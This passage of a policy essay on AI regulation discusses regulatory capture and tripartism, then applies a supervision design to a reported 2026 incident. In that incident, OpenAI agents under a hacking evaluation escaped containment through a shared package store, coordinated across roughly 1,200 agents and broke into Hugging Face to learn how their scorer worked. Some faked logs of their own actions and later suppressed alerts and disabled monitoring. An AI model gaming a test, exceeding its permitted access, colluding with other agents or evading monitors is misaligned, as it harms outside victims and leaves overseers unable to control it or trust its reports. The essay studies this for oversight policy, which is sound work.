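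Assigning verifiers by lottery would also protect developers. After the export controls in June, a company might reasonably fear that an administration that disliked it would assign it the harshest verifier.

Some of this would be harder for AI than for pollution audits in Gujarat, because a model test depends far more on the tester's skill and effort than a pollution reading does. If a second team finds a dangerous ability, the regulator can fairly ask why the first team missed it, but two teams that find nothing may both have missed one. Paying evaluators to agree would encourage them to run the same easy tests, so the regulator should instead look for evaluators that repeatedly miss what others find with similar time and access.

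There would also be few verifiers to choose from. If eight organisations could test cyber abilities and six had worked for some developer in the past year, a strict ban on industry contracts would leave two. It would be more practical to bar a verifier only from assessing its recent clients and to publish its other contracts. Pooled funding should gradually allow more organisations to operate without developers' fees.

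### Bringing in public interest groups

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for capture, which they called tripartism, would give a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in negotiations with the firm, and the same right to take the firm to court. A firm that had won over the regulator would have to win over the group as well, and other groups could compete to replace that group if it became too friendly with the firm.

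If an AI regulator quietly dropped a case about poorly protected model weights, the group would see the file and could itself sue the developer. That possibility might discourage officials from dropping the case.

One objection is that the group may not represent the public. Carpenter and Moss note that unions and activists can also steer regulation toward their own goals, because they may value safety or the environment more than the public does. Some groups also depend on industry money, such as Public First Action, which received a gift from Anthropic. Competition between groups only partly solves this, since the best-funded group may win.

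Another is that the firm will be less open. Regulators rely on candid conversations at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, and a developer's lawyers will advise it to keep quiet if someone in the room can sue. In AI, the information can also be dangerous. The results of testing whether a model can help make biological weapons could help an attacker, so each additional reader adds risk.

A limited version of tripartism would avoid most of these problems. Two or three public advocates with security clearances, nominated by different groups for fixed terms, could read the findings and sanction decisions, but not the technical details of weapons tests. If the regulator decided not to escalate a serious case, the advocates could demand written reasons within 14 days and ask a court to review them. They wouldn't attend routine meetings or choose the penalty. This version would be less powerful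 than full tripartism, but developers could still talk freely to examiners.

Advocacy groups haven't pushed for much of this. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for binding, government-set standards and mandatory, independent audits. They didn't ask for a role in enforcement or say who should choose the auditors.

### Whether strict rules protect the largest companies

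Capture can also produce rules that are too strict. A large company may support requirements it can afford because they would ruin a small rival. When Anthropic's chief executive called for binding regulation in June, Axios expected critics to accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar argument by the economist Kip Viscusi, who observed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a workplace cotton dust standard once they had paid to comply with it, presumably because the cost kept out newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the standard might have survived through inertia or because the public liked it. Similarly, Anthropic may profit from strict rules and also be right about the danger, so a legislature can't judge whether the rules are good from the company's motives.

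*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, argues that this kind of lobbying is probably not the main threat, because technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It suggests a greater risk is that other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, might use a powerful regulator to hold the technology back. The best protection is to limit the regulator to catastrophic risks, so that it cannot, for example, stop a model from drafting contracts.

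The cost to smaller developers depends on who has to comply. If audits and safety paperwork cost $10 million a year, that is about 0.015% of revenue for a company that earns $68 billion, and 20% for one that earns $50 million. But the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier covers only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, an average of about $333 million a year. For the smallest of these, $10 million is 3% of annual AI spending, which might be a burden but is unlikely to put them out of business.

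Delays in testing could do more to protect incumbents. If the government's testers can handle only a few models at a time, a large developer with a permanent compliance team will have its documents ready first, while a new company spends its investors' money waiting. A law that requires testing before release should therefore set deadlines for both the testers and the developer. Basing fees on developer size and publishing standard test methods would also help. All of these measures lower the cost of entering the market without exempting dangerous models from testing.

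## Applying the design to the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested on their hacking skills, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. The incident is a hard case for a supervision regime because it began inside a developer's own research systems, where AI laws are weakest. It is also unusually well documented, since OpenAI and an outside group have both published long accounts.

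### What the agents did

In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure its models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

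The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to use a shared store of software packages to message one another and reach the internet. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack relied on leaked login details and previously unknown software flaws.

The agents had already worked out the hidden codes, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway, while a few refused to take part.

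The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

METR's account is only partly independent. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI is therefore the main source for what its staff knew before the attack, and that knowledge matters most for deciding how a regulator should have treated the company.

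### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| **12 May** | An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents | Apparently nobody |
| **Late May** | Agents reach the internet | One internal team at OpenAI, which sees an agent using the messages and forbidden internet access |
| **27 June** | A security alert leads to the message board; on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop | OpenAI's security responders |
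| **5 July** | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of the software store, and shuts it down | The security team, whose leaders don't realise how much the agents are communicating |
| **7–8 July** | Testing resumes, and agents rebuild the message board and get back online | Apparently nobody |
| **11–13 July** | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects an attack but not its source |
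| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public and law enforcement, but still not the source |
| **19–20 July** | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| **21 July** | OpenAI discloses its role | Everyone |

OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in. It accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

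Officials responded much later. On 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to immediately give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Hawley sent 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and said it was reckless to continue testing after OpenAI detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026).

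The European Commission had demanded information from OpenAI by 9 October. In its first round of questions, it asked developers whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). California sued on 16 November, 119 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Only some of the relevant rules applied in July:

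| Rules | Status in July 2026 | Report goes to | Deadline | Is loss of control enough without physical harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | In force | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only if the model also deceives its developer and catastrophic risk rises |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Starts in January 2027 | A state office | 72 hours | The same |
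| **EU code of practice** | In force for signatories, but no fines until August | The AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, if it leads to such a breach |

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, and three of their four categories require actual harm, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The break-in injured nobody, so only the fourth category could apply, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

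There is some evidence of deception. METR found that agents had researched how to fake or delete records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful, small-scale faking. The exception for tests probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and that faking a test score doesn't make a catastrophe much more likely. LawAI calls the answer "far from clear".

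No regulator could have settled this on 20 July. METR's team first visited on 29 July, and the date OpenAI itself discovered the faked records isn't public.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a better definition, which the state later gave up. It also covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of the developer's controls, if either showed an increased risk of critical harm. This definition would probably have covered the break-in without anyone having to prove deception. The FRONTIER Act would create federal reporting duties similar to California's, so the same argument could arise there.

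In Europe, the dispute is about whether the model was on the market. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside this duty, because the Act exempts testing before release and Article 55 applies to models already on the market. MLex (2026) points out that the exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, though it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a contained test.

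DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues more simply that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product in Europe. This seems the strongest argument for a duty to report, since GPT-5.6 agents also ran code on a Hugging Face server. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) likewise concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the research model had acted alone, the duty would have been much more doubtful, even though the danger would have been almost the same.

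OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company had filed no formal report about another case, in which outside researchers say its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems in May. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

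Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which agents used a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. Euractiv says the company didn't, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed it did. The Commission wouldn't say when.

### When the reporting clock should start

The definition of an incident affects how early a regulator hears about it. These are the deadlines if the clock had started at each of OpenAI's three discoveries:

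| Discovery | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **27 June**, the message board | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| **5 July**, control of the software store | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| **20 July**, the link to Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The break-in began on 11 July. If OpenAI had been required to report the 5 July discovery, a regulator would have been warned beforehand under either of the shorter deadlines, but not under California's 15-day deadline. Under the present definitions, though, the developer can reasonably wait to report until someone outside the company is a victim.

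A better law would require a developer to report within 72 hours when its model enters an outside system without permission or takes administrator-level control of the developer's own systems. This would apply regardless of whether anyone was harmed or the model was for sale. Smaller attempts to cheat could go into a quarterly summary, since reporting each one separately would overwhelm the regulator.

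The first report should be short and easy to correct. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the main model "pre-release" and said the agents had wanted the test's solutions. A week later it explained that the model was never intended for release, and METR's account of the motive came a month after that. If a company fears punishment for honest early mistakes, it will delay its report until its lawyers are certain of the details.

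Küsters also wants something like aviation's independent accident investigators, who cover test flights as well as commercial ones. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms and suggested that the law should make investigations compulsory after severe incidents. Compulsory investigations would be a clear improvement on the six days that OpenAI chose to offer, though it was fairly generous with its data.

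### California's suit and OpenAI's defence

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, didn't need to resolve any of this to sue OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. SB 53's $1 million cap on fines doesn't limit either remedy.

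OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. It also points to its published reports, stronger safeguards and new system for identifying misbehaving agents. The objection to being singled out is fair in one way, since an Anthropic model also got into outside organisations. But it doesn't help much against Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If every lab knew about the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have predicted the attack.

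OpenAI has better arguments. It had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. It announced its role the day after discovering it. Hugging Face's chief executive said there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Companies also need to run dangerous tests to learn which safeguards a model requires.

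The June alert is the main weakness in this defence. Whether "knowingly" applies may depend on what OpenAI's managers understood when the tests continued, and again when they resumed on 7 July. California can seek internal messages and testimony about this through the lawsuit, but in June no outside official had the access needed to find out.

The suit could also discourage other developers from publishing as much as OpenAI did. METR writes that it was aware of a similar risk when negotiating the wording of its report. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem, because developers that said nothing would be breaking the law.

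### The tier and the inspection

OpenAI would be in the top tier of any sensible regime. If the tier is assigned to the company, the duties also cover its unreleased models, without anyone having to establish which model did what. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but hasn't published its training compute, so a regulator would need access to company records to check whether it was above 10^26 operations.

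Capability thresholds are less helpful here. The agents attacked Hugging Face during the test meant to show how dangerous they were, so no regulator could have had the result in advance. Strong containment and monitoring therefore have to be in place during testing, on the assumption that the model may cross the threshold.

In June, the most useful question for an examiner to ask would have been which activities OpenAI's monitors didn't cover. OpenAI had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on these tests. OpenAI could have answered the question from information it already had, without anyone knowing about the hidden flaws.

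OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Küsters also warns that when monitors run continuously, a real warning can get lost among alerts from millions of transcripts.

A resident examiner would have had a second chance after 27 June to read the security log and ask why the test was still running. An inspector visiting once every six months would have had only about an 8% chance of arriving in the two weeks between the alert and the break-in. Even a resident examiner might have accepted the on-call staff's explanation, because nobody then knew that the agents would attack another company.

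### The starting rung

A developer whose model breaks into another company's systems has broken the rules only if it also failed to carry out one of its own duties. The regulator would therefore first have to identify such a failure by OpenAI, such as not monitoring its tests or not reporting the loss of control on time.

On 20 July, OpenAI had only just discovered that agents had administrator-level access to part of its computing systems, and it couldn't yet have known everything they had taken. If the law had contained both duties, the regulator should have treated the risk as possibly irreversible until OpenAI could rule out the theft of a model's weights. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, the agents didn't take any weights.

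The next step under the design depends on when OpenAI "knew". If the reporting deadline runs from 20 July, the company reported promptly and would face a freeze on new uses of the affected model, but no fine. If it runs from 5 July, the company reported late and would face a revenue-linked fine and a freeze on all new releases and internal uses, which could have delayed Astra's launch in September.

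The clock should start when security staff have the relevant facts, even if they haven't told their managers. Otherwise a developer would benefit from poor internal communication. But OpenAI's responders knew only some of the facts on 5 July, and a regulator would need their messages from that week to determine how much they knew. In a doubtful case like this, the regulator could reasonably freeze only the affected models at first and decide on the fine later. An outside monitor would also suit a company whose staff had seen the warning signs and failed to pass them on.

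### Whether an emergency order would have helped

The best time to issue an emergency order was between 8 and 13 July, but no regulator could have known one was needed. OpenAI hadn't noticed that the agents were back online. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by 16 July but didn't know who was responsible.

OpenAI was already stopping the tests itself by the time it knew about the break-in. An order could still have made the stop legally binding and preserved the evidence. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. An outside team might have found that version sooner.

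An order naming only the main research model would have been too narrow. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model used access material left by earlier agents to take control of an OpenAI computing cluster. The order would have needed to cover all hacking tests with reduced safeguards, whichever model was being tested.

Regulators had little reason to take GPT-5.6 away from the public. OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI made this measurement itself, so a regulator should have had it checked, but customers could have kept using the product in the meantime.

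Probably neither of the emergency powers described earlier would have worked. The EU's powers weren't available until August and require a breach. The FRONTIER Act's power would require an imminent catastrophic risk. The agents were pursuing a better test score, and the damage they did was far below the bill's threshold. The Commerce Secretary would have had to base the case on what the agents might do next, which even OpenAI couldn't predict. A lower trigger would make sense for orders that affect only internal tests, because they delay research without cutting off any customers.

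### When to step down

OpenAI's first repair shows why a freeze should not be lifted as soon as the known flaws are fixed. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents found new routes the next day. Küsters concludes that fixing a particular flaw is no longer enough, and that the test should be whether the system can get back to the same state by another route.

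The regulator should lift the freeze only after an outside team has spent several weeks trying to break out of the repaired environment with equally capable models. The monitors should cover every test in which a model can use software tools, and a named person should have the authority to stop a run.

OpenAI has adopted some of this. It now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied on 27 June, anyone who wanted the test to continue would have had to show that the alert was false. When OpenAI published its account on 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

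METR wasn't asked to check these repairs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to determine whether a developer's fixes address the underlying causes. It also reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Even a successful check could soon become outdated. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A regulator that had lifted the freeze in September because the new monitors worked would have had to check them again within weeks. Closer inspection should therefore continue through OpenAI's next two major models, starting with Astra.
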